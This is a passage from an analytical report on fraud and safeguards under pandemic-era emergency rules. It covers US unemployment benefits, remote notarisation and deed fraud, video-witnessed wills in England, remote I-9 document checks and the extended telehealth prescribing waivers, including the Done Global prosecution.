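So matching names and numbers would probably have prevented less than a quarter of the fraud in GAO's lowest estimate. The comparison is rough, since PRAC and GAO used different methods, and PRAC left out dead people's numbers because some of those people may have been alive when they applied. Still, it suggests that most unemployment fraudsters either had complete and accurate stolen details or were real people lying about their circumstances. Document and face checks might have stopped many of the first group but would not have stopped the second.

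Self-certification made fraud by the second group possible. GAO found an applicant who claimed to have closed a lawn-care business because of COVID-19 in early February 2020, when the state had no reported cases or restrictions. The state paid the applicant more than $4,000 over 28 weeks without trying to verify the claim. Self-certification also helped identity thieves, because they did not have to forge work histories for their victims.

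The Labor Department estimated that 35.9% of PUA payments were improper, against 21.5% in the ordinary programme. PUA paid out $131.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity*. At the ordinary rate, improper PUA payments would have been about $19 billion lower. That difference gives a sense of how much PUA's looser rules added, but the figures include honest errors and payments the department could not confirm as valid.

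They also leave out the weekly supplement that Congress funded separately and added to each claim. The average PUA benefit was $232 a week, so for the first few months the $600 supplement more than tripled what a false claim was worth. That attracted organised criminals, including groups abroad.

The unemployment system had other weaknesses before the pandemic. According to PRAC, more than a tenth of unemployment payments had been improper in 15 of the previous 19 years. The Labor Department had been working with states on an emergency plan for a surge in claims, but no state had implemented it by March 2020. Funding was based on previous years' claims, and unemployment had been low, so many states had their smallest staffs since the 1970s. One state was running its system on a mainframe from that decade.

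When claims surged, many states moved their fraud investigators over to processing claims. The Labor Department told PRAC that a state has only a week to resolve a question about eligibility, and must pay the claimant if it can't. Most states also dropped the usual unpaid first week, with the federal government's encouragement, which left them less time to catch false claims. Backdating made each mistake more expensive. GAO found that one state took about a month after the application to reject a claimant for failing an identity check, and had already paid out more than $9,000.

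GAO reached its earlier minimum estimate of $60 billion in fraud by applying the lowest plausible fraud rate in the ordinary programme in 2021 to all unemployment spending. The ordinary programme could check claims with employers and did not rely on self-certification in the same way, so a large part of the loss would probably have happened even without PUA's special rules. Identity thieves had also targeted the ordinary programme, and some states ran PUA on the same computer systems, though others hired contractors to build new ones.

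Missing identity checks were probably the largest single gap, because stolen identities appear in most of the prosecuted cases. Officials in three of the 14 states GAO interviewed also singled out identity verification as especially helpful. But simpler measures that don't require a selfie, such as flagging an email address or bank account used to collect hundreds of benefits, would have saved some of the money.

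### What the checks cost genuine claimants

Delays were already a serious problem before most states had an identity vendor. GAO found that a ten-week wait for a first payment was common, The Washington Times (2022) reported. Somebody who had lost all their income could go ten weeks without rent money. Identity theft could also hold up a victim's benefits if the thief had already claimed in their name.

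Stricter checks added to this. At the end of 2020, California stopped payments on about 1.1 million claims it suspected were fraudulent. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises its lawmakers, reported in 2022 that more than half were legitimate. The previous section's invented example had the same pattern, except that the legitimate claimants in California were already relying on the money.

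ID.me was the best-known of the vendors that states hired. It usually asked claimants for a photo of an identity document and a selfie, and those who failed could ask for a video call with an employee. In 2022, House investigators reported that average waits for these calls had exceeded four hours in some states the year before. Claimants who made no mistakes could still face these waits because they had an old phone or had recently changed their name.

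The most public backlash was against the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which planned to make people verify their identity through ID.me to use their online tax accounts. Privacy groups and members of Congress from both parties objected to compulsory facial recognition. In February 2022 the IRS said it would move away from the requirement, and two weeks later it let taxpayers choose between the selfie and a live video interview without facial recognition. The IRS kept remote identity checks, and it needed only weeks to make the change because it had not yet required most taxpayers to use the new system.

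Nobody has produced a national count of genuine unemployment claimants whom vendors delayed or rejected, so it is impossible to say whether the checks did more good than harm overall, even if one accepts GAO's estimate of the fraud.

### What is still unfinished

Most states now have better tools than they had in 2020. The main shared one, the Integrity Data Hub, lets states compare claims across state lines and look for suspicious patterns. By March 2026, 52 of the 53 state and territorial agencies were using it to some degree, according to the Labor Department's inspector general. States can choose which of its services to use, and the department cannot require them to use any.

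Progress on prison records has been slower. The Social Security Administration keeps a list of prisoners, who are generally ineligible for unemployment benefits and whose Social Security numbers thieves also steal. The number of agencies that could check claims against the list rose from 11 of 53 in September 2022 to 27 by December 2025. Another 16 were working on it, and ten had not applied. The Labor Department said approval took about two weeks on its newer route, but the five states with confirmed dates had waited 150 days on average. Washington State stopped trying in April 2025 because it considered identity theft a higher priority. Claims in federal prisoners' names were a small part of the payments the inspector general flagged, about $267 million, but the delays show how long even a simple database connection can take.

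Several recommendations are also open. In September 2023 the inspector general urged the Labor Department to build its own capacity to analyse claims data, but the department had not done so by April 2026. It said it lacked the money for a team and that the work would duplicate the Integrity Data Hub. A 2015 recommendation that states look for many claims coming from one internet address was still open in July 2024. The department had asked for legal power to make states check claims against federal databases, but the president's 2026 budget left out its proposal on prison records.

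After Congress cut antifraud funding in 2023, the Labor Department could send its expert review teams to only 36 of the 45 states that had asked for them, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023).

The department now keeps a list of 18 fraud risks and requires states to submit plans every six months for dealing with them. It is also meant to evaluate every quarter whether those plans are working, but it could not provide any evidence of these evaluations when the inspector general's auditors asked.

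## What became of the emergency rules on signing, witnessing and hiring?

It is much clearer what happened to the emergency rules than how much harm they did. Auditors could estimate unemployment fraud because states had a record of every payment, but frauds involving signatures and work documents are harder to count because years can pass before anyone notices them. *Watchdog calls for NJ legislators to do more to prevent real estate fraud* (DiFilippo, 2026) describes a New Jersey man who learned that somebody had sold his vacant land only when he went to pay his property tax. A family may not read a will until decades after the witnesses signed it.

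### Notarising by video

Notaries can work by video in two ways. In a remote ink notarisation, the signer signs a paper document on camera and sends it to the notary, who signs and stamps it. In a remote online notarisation, the signer and the notary work on an electronic document in specialised software. The software checks the signer's identity, records the session and seals the file so that any later change can be detected.

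Before the pandemic, the American Land Title Association (ALTA) and the Mortgage Bankers Association had written a model law for the online method. It requires a notary who does not know the signer to look at an identity document on camera, while outside services separately check the document and the person. The notary must also keep a recording and use tamper-evident documents. Many governors allowed the ink method instead, which needed little more than a printer and a video call. ALTA warned title agents that emergency orders did not necessarily meet the model's anti-fraud standards, and told them to contact their insurers before relying on one.

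Arizona had already written rules much like the industry model, and its governor moved their start date forward from 1 July to 10 April 2020. The table compares these rules with three emergency orders for paper documents, based on details from the National Notary Association's *States Take Emergency Action On Remote Notarization And Signers' ID*.

| Safeguard | Paper orders in Colorado, Connecticut and Hawaii | Arizona's online rules |
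|---|---|---|
| Identity of a signer the notary does not know | Usually an identity document shown on camera | Identity document on camera, software analysis of the document, and knowledge questions, or a witness who knows the signer |
| Recording | Required, but Hawaii let notaries store it unsecured | Required for five years, with a password or encryption and a backup |
| Finished document | Notary could stamp a faxed or emailed copy | Electronic record, protected from unauthorised access |

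Under the paper orders, an impostor with a good forged licence could succeed unless the notary spotted a problem over webcam. Arizona's notaries had software to help them. An emailed copy with an inked stamp also doesn't show whether someone has swapped a page, so the parties to a dispute would have to rely on the recording.

Forgers can also exploit online documents at the offices that record deeds. Jones, Raymond and colleagues (2025) explained in *Deed Fraud Study Final Report*, prepared for Virginia's legislature, that these offices often receive electronic deeds as printouts, which lack the digital certificate that proves the document is authentic. Once an office has scanned the printout, a forger can copy the image of the notary's stamp and paste it onto another deed.

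Courts had to decide whether to uphold documents that did not quite follow the emergency orders. In New York, a separating couple showed a notary their driving licences on Zoom and signed their agreement while he watched. They had no scanner, so they posted it to him, and he completed his certificate about four days later. One of them then asked the court to void the agreement because the governor's order had called for a prompt fax or email. The judge upheld it, according to DLA Piper's *Remote notarization is here to stay* (2021). The law firm took the case to mean that small departures from procedure may not matter if the notary has achieved the purpose of the check. But this was one ruling about two people who had both plainly signed, so it gives little indication of how a court would treat an impostor's signature.

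Most of the emergency orders have expired. Arkansas's lapsed in February 2021, Connecticut's in June and Hawaii's in August, while Georgia's lasted until April 2022. Illinois legislators repealed the act containing the state's emergency authority in June 2021, and until a new law took effect, it was unclear whether notaries there could work remotely.

Permanent online notarisation laws spread quickly. Mayer Brown counted 22 states with such laws in April 2020, and DLA Piper counted 36 in August 2021. California's legislature passed the 45th in September 2023. CertifID, which sells fraud protection for property sales, puts the total at 47 in *How to find the right online notary*. Georgia was still debating a bill in 2026.

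Lawmakers in most states therefore replaced the improvised paper method with the stricter online one, although some of the new laws also allow ink. Alabama and South Dakota were the exceptions in 2021, with permanent laws that covered only the ink method. An Alabama law that took effect on 1 October 2026 bars remote notarisation of deeds in certain transactions, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *July 1 2026 Bill Tracking Report* (2026).

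Knowledge questions are the clearest weakness that the permanent laws kept. NIST's ban on them does not bind notaries, and Virginia still lets online notaries use them as one of two required checks. Members of the advisory group behind the Virginia study strongly supported the questions, saying they made impersonation harder, but Jones and colleagues listed them as a vulnerability. Texas was already using such questions before the pandemic and required at least four correct answers out of five, according to a notary's comment to the National Notary Association (2019).

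Congress has not passed the SECURE Notarization Act, which would let notaries in every state work online under federal minimum standards and require states to recognise each other's notarisations. The House approved it by voice vote in February 2023, but the Senate did not pass it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, and the House and Senate versions were still in committee on 1 July 2026. ALTA and the mortgage bankers support it, and their members would gain from faster closings. Until it passes, each state decides how strict its checks are.

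### Has remote notarisation increased deed fraud?

In a typical deed fraud, an impostor claims to own vacant land with no mortgage, offers it cheaply for a quick cash sale and avoids meeting anyone. The real owner finds out after the buyer has paid.

Complaints of real estate fraud to the FBI rose from 9,359 in 2024 to 12,368 in 2025, and reported losses from about $173.5 million to $275 million, according to Janoski (2026), in *New Jersey deed fraud is rising. Watchdog urges state action*. These totals include property fraud other than deed theft. New Jersey had at least 135 reported deed frauds between 2020 and March 2026, the second-highest number in the country, and the FBI thinks the real number is higher.

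Title insurers also report more attempts. In a survey by ALTA (2026), 59% of firms had seen at least one impostor trying to sell a property in the previous calendar year, up from 28% in the association's 2024 survey. The 2026 survey had only 245 responses, compared with 783 in 2024, and firms that have encountered fraud may be more likely to respond, so the true increase could be smaller. There was probably still some increase, because the share reporting an attempt in the previous month also rose, from 19% to 45%.

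In a September 2026 report on deed fraud, New Jersey's State Commission of Investigation blamed part of the rise on the decline of face-to-face sales. County clerks and prosecutors told its investigators that impostors had taken advantage of this decline. But the commission was referring to the whole sale, not just the signing, because the seller may never meet the estate agent, the lawyer or the buyer. It also blamed easier online access to land records. New Jersey does not track deed theft statewide, so the commission could not measure how much each change contributed.

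Remote signing is part of the usual method of vacant property fraud. The Arkansas Real Estate Commission's *ALTA Wire Fraud Advisory Vacant Property Fraud* describes a fake seller who refuses to sign in person, asks for a remote notary, then also poses as the notary and returns forged documents. Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 case in Hallandale Beach, Florida, in which a fraudster used a deepfake on a video call with an online notary.

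In the Arkansas example, though, no notary checked anyone's identity. Title firms said in 2024 that the most common notary problems in these frauds were fake notary credentials (43%) and real credentials used without permission (31%), according to WRE News' *Study* (2024). Stricter identity checks by honest notaries would not stop a forger who has bought a rubber stamp. They might push more fraudsters towards forgery, which is a reason to improve the checks on stamps too. Jones and colleagues found that online credentials are harder to fake, because a forger would need access to the notary's account with the company that issues the digital certificate.

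In-person notarisation was never a reliable barrier to fraud either. In about two-thirds of notary misconduct cases in Colorado, the notary had notarised a signature without the signer being there, according to figures that Jones and colleagues cite. A community organiser in Detroit stole more than 30 homes with forged deeds. Virginia required no training for either in-person or online notaries. An in-person notary there could accept a single identity document and keep no record, while an online notary who did not know the signer normally had to use two methods to check identity and keep a journal.

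Some in-person checks do work. The National Notary Association (2026) described an impostor who used a homeowner's personal details to try to borrow about $450,000 against a house in Charlotte, North Carolina. An attorney and a notary uncovered the fraud by visiting the house. This worked because they chose where to meet, and an impostor cannot easily be at home in the victim's house. Meeting at an office would have been a much weaker test, because the impostor could have brought a forged licence.

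The same reasoning explains why ALTA's *Seller Impersonation Fraud in Real Estate* recommends a vetted remote online notary where state law allows one, even though ALTA treats a seller's request for a remote signing as a warning sign. An impostor gains most by choosing the notary, and a title company removes that advantage by choosing one itself, whether the signing is online or in person.

Many prosecutions do not settle whether remote notarisation played a part in the fraud. In November 2026 a Texan, Moshe Levi, pleaded guilty to his part in a scheme that used forged driving licences and passports to sell vacant land in four states, in transactions worth more than $1.5 million. *Deed fraud scheme spanning four states costs Texas man $1.5M* (Once, 2026) does not report whether anyone notarised the deeds by video.

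Nobody has published a count of deed frauds by type of notarisation, so it is not possible to say which type is riskier. A useful comparison would also need the number of genuine signings of each type. ALTA estimates that fully or partly digital closings made up only 10% of US property deals in 2022, up from 7% in 2021. If they also accounted for about 10% of the frauds, they would be no riskier than other closings. The comparison would have to allow for the kind of property as well, since honest owners of distant vacant land also have good reasons to sign remotely.

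Most of the new state laws do not target remote notaries. Since July 2026 Virginia has required notaries to get some training and to keep records of paper notarisations for five years, which brings the rules for in-person notaries closer to those for online ones. Arizona will require a thumbprint in the notary's journal for certain property documents. Rhode Island now lets a notary turn away a signer who does not provide enough information for an identity check.

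### Wills

To let people witness wills by video, the government issued an order in September 2020 that widened the meaning of "presence" in the Wills Act 1837 to include a video link. It backdated the change so that wills already signed that way could count. The order had a sunset clause, under which it would expire on 31 January 2022 unless renewed. The government extended it once, to 31 January 2024.

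Video witnessing of wills had two safeguards, a careful procedure and a Ministry of Justice warning to use video only as a last resort. On a first call, both witnesses watched the person sign. According to Abbott's *Is witnessing wills via video legal in England and Wales?*, the will then had to go to the witnesses, who signed it on a second call while the person watched, ideally within 24 hours. A will has no effect until the witnesses have signed, so anyone who died while it was in the post would have left no valid will.

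A relative could have been applying pressure off camera during either call, and a solicitor is less able to judge over video whether an elderly client understands the document.

Ministers let the rule allowing wills to be witnessed by video lapse on 31 January 2024. Mike Freer, a justice minister, told the House of Commons that it had been necessary because of lockdowns but no longer was. He also cited the risk that people would not follow the formalities or would sign under pressure, according to Which?'s *Witnessing of wills by video comes to an end*. He did not point to a wave of fraudulent wills, but one would probably not be visible yet because disputes over wills usually begin after a death.

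Kubiak (2024), in *Government ends remote witnessing of Wills*, wrote that surveys suggested few people had used remote witnessing, since most preferred to see their witnesses in person or to wait. Abbott thought it unclear how widely people had used it. During lockdown, people also signed in safer ways, in front of witnesses through windows, across gardens and on car bonnets. Courts already accept a signing that the witnesses watch through a window.

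Solicitors disagreed about whether video witnessing should continue. Only half of the Law Society members who answered a survey supported it. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, called the method sensible during the pandemic but said it added a risk that solicitors had to manage. Kubiak, who handles inheritance disputes, argued that many people now treat witnessing as a formality, and suggested qualified electronic signatures, which need no witness. He accepted that this could make forgery harder but make it easier for relatives to apply pressure.

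The government did not ask anyone to sign again. Wills that people made by video before the deadline remain valid, and Abbott suggests repeating the signing in person if a dispute seems likely. This takes little effort, but people who have died or lost the mental capacity to make a will cannot do it, and relatives are most likely to challenge their wills.

The Law Commission, which had paused its work on wills during the pandemic, published its final report in May 2025. It recommended allowing electronic wills made with a reliable system that links each signature to the signer and protects the document from alteration. It also recommended keeping the two witnesses. Parliament would have to pass a new Act to allow electronic wills. The plan would make the document itself harder to forge, which the 2020 order had not attempted.

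### Work documents

The US relaxation for employers was originally set to last 60 days from March 2020, but ICE renewed it repeatedly until 31 July 2023. At first it applied only to employers whose whole workplace was operating remotely. From April 2021 employers could use it for any new hire who worked entirely from home because of COVID-19, until that person began to come in regularly.

Employers liked remote inspection. DHS received 512 comments on its August 2022 proposal to allow it permanently, and the vast majority were in favour. Some supporters were frustrated with the in-person rule, under which an employer with no office near a recruit has to find someone else to look at the documents. One commenter estimated that 54% of these stand-ins had filled in their part of the form incorrectly since May 2022. Opponents warned that counterfeits would pass easily over video and that dishonest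 employers would find it easier to hire people they knew had no right to work.

DHS published its final rule on 25 July 2023, a week before the relaxation ended. A permanent remote procedure must offer security equivalent to a physical inspection. DHS judged that a combination of fraud training, clear copies of every document, a live video call and enrolment in E-Verify met that test. E-Verify is a government system that compares the details on the form with DHS and Social Security records. DHS based its judgment mainly on the design of the procedure, and said it would use its audits of employers to look for any measurable effect on errors or fraud.

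| | In person | Pandemic relaxation | Permanent video option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any employer | Employers with remote staff | Employers in good standing with E-Verify |
| What the employer sees | Original documents, with the recruit present | Documents by video, fax or email | Copies first, then the same documents on a live video call |
| Database check | Only if the employer uses E-Verify | Only if the employer used E-Verify | Yes, for new recruits |

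Under the pandemic relaxation, an employer could accept an emailed scan and never see the recruit's face. The live call lets the employer compare the person with the photograph, and somebody must at least produce the physical card that appears in the copies.

DHS also kept its plan to have employers re-inspect the documents of everyone they had hired under the relaxation. The deadline was 30 August 2023, after ICE gave employers 30 days instead of the three it had first announced. According to Pillsbury, employers could re-inspect by video only if they had been in E-Verify when they first checked the person, had opened an E-Verify case for them and had done that first check by video. Other employers had to inspect the original documents in person. For a firm that had hired across the country for three years, that could mean flying staff out or finding a representative near each employee.

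Employers keep these forms themselves and show them to the government only during an inspection, so there is no central record of how many met the deadline. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warned clients to check their files for forms that nobody had updated, which it said were out of compliance. Although employers had an explicit deadline and a legal duty to re-verify, the government can find out whether they did only by auditing them one at a time.

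On 16 March 2026, ICE updated a fact sheet to allow immediate fines of $288 to $2,861 per form for more than ten kinds of Form I-9 error, according to Morgan Lewis' *ICE Rewrites the Rules on Form I-9 Violations* (2026). Employers used to have ten business days to correct these errors. Two of them concern remote inspection: failing to tick the box that shows the employer used the video option, and using that option without being in E-Verify. An employer with 200 faulty forms could owe between $57,600 and $572,200.

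ICE made the change without a public announcement or a formal rule, and nobody has yet tested in court whether that was lawful. Morgan Lewis, which sells advice on these forms and has a commercial reason to stress the danger, says a paperwork violation continues until the employer corrects it or no longer has to keep the form. Employers must keep the form for as long as the person works for them, so a pandemic mistake from 2021 can still lead to a fine if the employee still works there.

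### Impostors in remote jobs

The most serious known abuse of remote hiring involves North Korea, which has placed IT workers in American companies under stolen identities to earn money for its government. The workers need help inside the United States. In July 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for running a "laptop farm". She kept the companies' laptops online in her home so that employers believed their staff were working in the country. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived more than 300 US companies and brought in more than $17 million.

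The scheme ran from about October 2020 to October 2023, nearly the same period as the I-9 relaxation, but the indictment gives a reason to doubt that remote inspection made it possible. Prosecutors quoted messages in which Chapman asked the overseas workers to find someone else to do their "physical I9s", because she could go to federal prison for falsifying federal documents. Her accomplices were getting past the in-person procedure too. Employers can appoint anyone as their inspector, so a company that has never met its recruit may accept a helper the recruit suggests.

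The growth of remote work probably mattered more than the inspection rule. A company that interviews, hires, pays and supervises someone entirely online has few chances to notice that it has the wrong person, and a document check in the first few days adds only one more.

The permanent video option would stop some of these impostors, because they would need a good forgery or a convincing deepfake to get through the live call. E-Verify would catch an invented name or number but, like other database matches, is much weaker against a stolen identity.

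ICE's new fines punish employers who leave boxes empty or use the wrong procedure, but the legal standard for documents is still whether they reasonably appear genuine. A company that fills in every field and accepts a convincing forgery has therefore complied with the law.

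## Why have temporary US telehealth rules lasted since 2020?

Early in the pandemic, US officials also relaxed three sets of rules on remote medical care, and so far only one relaxation has ended. The health department stopped fining doctors who saw patients over ordinary video apps, but made them liable again in August 2023. The DEA let doctors prescribe controlled drugs to patients they had never examined, and that permission lasts until 15 August 2027. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, began paying for video appointments at home and can continue to do so until the end of 2027.

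The drug waiver will outlast the privacy waiver by four years, even though an addictive drug prescribed to a stranger can do more damage than a consultation over the wrong app. Risk does not explain the difference, and who has to change when a waiver ends seems to matter more. A doctor can switch video apps with little trouble to anyone, but a patient whose only prescriber works several hours away cannot easily replace the doctor.

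### Why privacy enforcement could return

Privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) require doctors to have a contract, called a business associate agreement, with their video supplier. From 17 March 2020, the health department's Office for Civil Rights suspended penalties for good-faith consultations held without one.

The office issued three similar notices, covering COVID testing sites, online vaccination booking, and data that suppliers passed to public health authorities. These and the telehealth notice depended on the public health emergency, which the health secretary had to keep renewing. In February 2023 he announced that he would let it lapse. The office then confirmed in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, that all four notices would end with the emergency at 11.59 p.m. on 11 May.

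Only remote consultations got a transition period. HHS, the health department, announced that doctors would have another 90 days, until 9 August, to make any changes they needed to see patients privately and securely. They had almost four months from the notice's publication on 13 April.

The office didn't need to write a new rule because the old one had stayed in force throughout. A doctor who was breaking the rules could comply by switching to an existing supplier that would sign the contract. The patient kept the same doctor and appointment, and might have noticed only a different link in the reminder email.

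The office also decided not to punish doctors for anything they had done under the notices while the notices were in force. This made the return to normal much easier for doctors than for employers, who had to re-inspect the documents of everyone they had hired under the relaxed rules. Doctors did not have to trace patient information that had already passed through an unsuitable app. The notice also did not require them to report whether they had switched to suitable apps, so the number who did when penalties returned is uncertain.

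### One examination, and seven exceptions

The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 requires a doctor to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug online. According to DEA's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025), that one examination meets the requirement indefinitely, even if it was for a different reason. A psychiatrist who examined a patient for insomnia in 2015 could therefore prescribe them a stimulant by video in 2025, as long as there was a legitimate medical reason.

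Requiring one in-person examination is a fairly weak medical safeguard, since an old examination is little evidence of a patient's health today. The rule's main value is that it limits how many patients a doctor can prescribe to, since a doctor cannot meet thousands of strangers in a week. A check-up with a local GP generally does not satisfy the rule for an online psychiatrist, because the prescriber must do the examination.

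Congress also listed seven kinds of telemedicine that are exempt from the examination. DEA has relied on three of them since 2020:

- During a declared public health emergency, doctors may prescribe remotely. This was the basis for the original waiver.
- DEA and the health department may jointly allow other remote prescribing if they find it consistent with "effective controls against diversion". Diversion means the movement of controlled drugs from medical supply into illegal use. All four extensions relied on this exception.
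- DEA may give selected doctors a special registration. It had the power to set up this scheme from 2008 but did not finish the rules until November 2026.

Two DEA letters in March 2020 set out the waiver. It required a live video consultation, but a phone call was enough for drugs that treat opioid addiction, such as buprenorphine, itself a milder opioid. The waiver was due to end with the emergency, but officials have kept extending it.

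| Step | Published | Permission lasts until | Days left before the old deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency waiver | 25 and 31 March 2020 | End of the emergency, 11 May 2023 | – |
| First extension | 10 May 2023 | 11 November 2023, or a year later for existing patients | 1 |
| Second extension | 10 October 2023 | 31 December 2024 | 32 |
| Third extension | 19 November 2024 | 31 December 2025 | 42 |
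| Fourth extension | 31 December 2025 | 31 December 2026 | 0 |
| Final rule | 2 December 2026 | 15 August 2027 | 29 |

### Why DEA's deadlines kept moving

DEA had no intermediate rule ready when the emergency ended. In March 2023 it had proposed two permanent rules that would have kept some remote prescribing, and it received 38,369 comments within a month, many of them asking for changes. It held two days of public listening sessions that September. In January 2025 it proposed a different scheme, based on special registrations, and received another 6,475 comments. Until it finished a permanent rule, officials could only extend the waiver in full or let the 2008 rule return immediately.

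DEA and its critics called the second option the "telemedicine cliff". Every remote patient's missing examination would have become a violation on the same day. These patients would all have needed appointments at once, either with their own prescriber, who might have no office in their state, or with a new one. In *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026), Las Vegas psychiatrist Sid Khurana said that a patient in rural Nevada might have had to drive six hours to continue treatment. Delay can be dangerous because suddenly stopping a sedative such as Xanax can cause seizures, and people who stop buprenorphine often return to stronger opioids.

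Ending the rules would probably have affected many patients. DEA cited an estimate that 258 healthcare organisations issued 44.6 million prescriptions for controlled drugs in 2024, and that more than 7 million of them, about 16%, had no earlier examination in person. The estimate should be treated with some caution because the data were unpublished and DEA took them from a summary by an unnamed party with an interest in the rule. It also counts prescriptions rather than people, and some of those people could easily have got to a clinic. But even if the true share were half as large, a great many patients would have had to find an in-person appointment or go without their prescriptions.

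Each extension made the next deadline harder to enforce, because doctors kept accepting patients they had never met. DEA's first extension, in May 2023, would have prevented this by closing the waiver to new patients on 11 November and giving those already in treatment another year. The number of people who needed an in-person examination would have stopped growing, and they would have had time to arrange one.

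A month before the cut-off, DEA replaced this plan with an extension for everyone until the end of 2024. The cut-off would also have harmed new patients with no local doctor, who would have had no lawful way to get these drugs remotely. But each new patient who signed up with an online clinic in 2024 added to the number of people the next deadline would hurt.

The repeated deadlines also kept recreating emergency conditions at DEA. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments. DEA skipped this step for the fourth extension, arguing that there was too little time before the third expired, on a date DEA itself had set 13 months earlier. It also argued that the fourth extension was consistent with effective controls against diversion because its duration was limited. By the end of 2026 the four extensions had together lasted more than three and a half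 years.

The waiver also weakened permanent safeguards that DEA had already written. In January 2025 DEA and the health department published two narrower rules, one for buprenorphine and the other for patients of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA rule, *Continuity of Care via Telemedicine for Veterans Affairs Patients* (Federal Register, 2025), requires doctors to check the state's prescription records. If the state has none, they must check the VA's own before prescribing more than a week's supply. Both rules took effect on 31 December 2025 after two delays, but DEA confirmed that doctors could still use the general waiver, which had fewer requirements.

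### Medicare's payment rules

Before the pandemic, Medicare paid for remote appointments mainly at rural facilities and with a short list of clinicians, according to Medical Economics (2026). In 2020 Congress suspended these limits. *Understanding Congress' Latest Extension of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities*, from the law firm McGuireWoods, explains that the change let more kinds of practitioner see patients at home, wherever they lived.

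The limits controlled what Medicare would pay for, so lifting them did not remove an identity check or a medical examination. If they came back, a doctor could still lawfully see a Medicare patient by video, but Medicare would not pay for the visit. The waiver's long life is therefore weak evidence about security, though it helps explain why temporary rules last.

Congress has extended the payment rules several times, often for short periods, and now attaches the extensions to its annual funding bills. The dates therefore follow the budget calendar more than any evidence about video appointments. The latest ones show what happens when a funding deal is late:

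| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The payment rules expired, and stayed expired for 41 days |
| November 2025 | Congress restored them until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | They expired again |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signed a funding law extending them to 31 December 2027 |

The February law also covered the gap retroactively, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*. The American College of Physicians' *Expiration of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities* reports that Medicare officials said they would treat care given during the government shutdown as if there had been no lapse. The rules now expire on 31 December 2027. A bill, the CONNECT for Health Act, would make them permanent, according to *Congress Extends Telehealth Flexibilities Through 2027* from AADSM, a professional body for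 dentists who treat sleep disorders.

The autumn lapse is the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when a deadline is missed. Brown University researchers, whose work the DEA cited in its fourth extension, used national medical records to count remote visits in traditional Medicare and found that they fell by 24% in the first 17 days. In several states, including Florida, New York and Washington, they fell by nearly 40% or more.

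This was a before-and-after count, so it doesn't show how many patients saw a doctor in person instead and how many saw nobody. It also understates what a permanent end would do, because many doctors probably kept seeing patients in the expectation that Congress would pay them later, as it did. Each time Congress pays retroactively, doctors have more reason to ignore the next deadline, and Congress has more reason to think that missing one does little harm.

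The DEA used the Medicare figures to argue that its own waiver should continue. The comparison is reasonable but loose, because a Medicare doctor could risk not being paid, whereas a doctor who prescribed stimulants without the required examination would have broken drug law.

### What went wrong under the waiver

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Done Global, a Californian company that sold subscriptions for the treatment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The waiver let it offer Adderall and similar stimulants without an in-person visit, according to the legal information site FindLaw. In November 2025 a jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of illegally distributing controlled drugs and conspiring to defraud insurers. In July 2026 a judge sentenced Ruthia He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each $1 million.

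The IRS helped investigate the case, and its *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026) describes how Done operated. The company spent more than $40 million on social media advertising that persuaded people they had ADHD. It capped first appointments at half the usual length and pressed clinicians to diagnose the condition and prescribe stimulants. Once a patient had a diagnosis, software generated refill requests automatically. Done paid some clinicians up to $60,000 a month to sign prescriptions every 30 seconds, and fired or refused to hire those who would not take part.

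The company distributed more than 37 million pills, and insurers paid about $12.3 million for them based on false paperwork. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Refills continued while patients were held in psychiatric hospitals and, in some cases, after they had died. Three mothers testified that they had begged the company to stop supplying their children. Brody personally prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 people, or about 60 each, without evaluating any of them or reading their records.

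An in-person exam requirement would have made this very hard, because Brody could not have met 6,559 people at anything like that speed. But Done also broke the rules the waiver left in place. Doctors still needed a legitimate medical purpose and a live conversation with the patient, and an automatic refill request provided neither. Prosecutors could therefore convict the two executives under ordinary drug law, without a new telemedicine rule. The Justice Department's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme* reports that a grand jury also indicted the company, along with a Florida medical practice, in December 2025.

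The case also shows how long ordinary law can take. National pharmacy chains were blocking Done's prescriptions in 2022, and Ruthia He set up a second company to get around the blocks, but the convictions came three years later. *SF Telehealth CEO Gets Six Years In Prison, $1 Million Fine* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a woman told the court at the sentencing that her brother had died after a Done clinician misdiagnosed him and he relapsed.

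One company's crimes cannot show how common such prescribing is. Done's 37 million pills would amount to a little over 600,000 prescriptions over several years if each was for 60 pills, which is only a guess. The 258 organisations in DEA's estimate wrote more than ten times as many without an examination in 2024 alone, and nothing suggests most of those were improper. The 34 pharmacies that supplied websites before the Ryan Haight Act dispensed far more pills in a single year, though of a different drug. But prosecutors count only the schemes they find, and Done drew attention partly because it advertised so heavily.

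Opponents of the waiver also worry about addiction treatment. Dan Reck, who runs a company with opioid treatment clinics, told a DEA listening session in 2023 that without regular visits and drug tests some online providers would become "buprenorphine mills", Backus reported. Reck's clinics compete with those providers, and his claim was a prediction. But he has a point about drug tests, because a patient who is selling buprenorphine may look well on a video call, while a supervised test could show that they are not taking it.

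Restoring the examination would not prevent all careless online prescribing. *The Rise of Telehealth 'Pill Mills'* (Semuels, 2026) describes an elderly man whose blood pressure kept falling while his doctor changed his medicines to correct it. After many questions and appointments, the doctor discovered that the man had bought an erectile dysfunction drug from a telehealth website. Such drugs are not controlled substances, so the Ryan Haight Act did not require an examination for them in 2019 and does not require one now.

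### What patients gained

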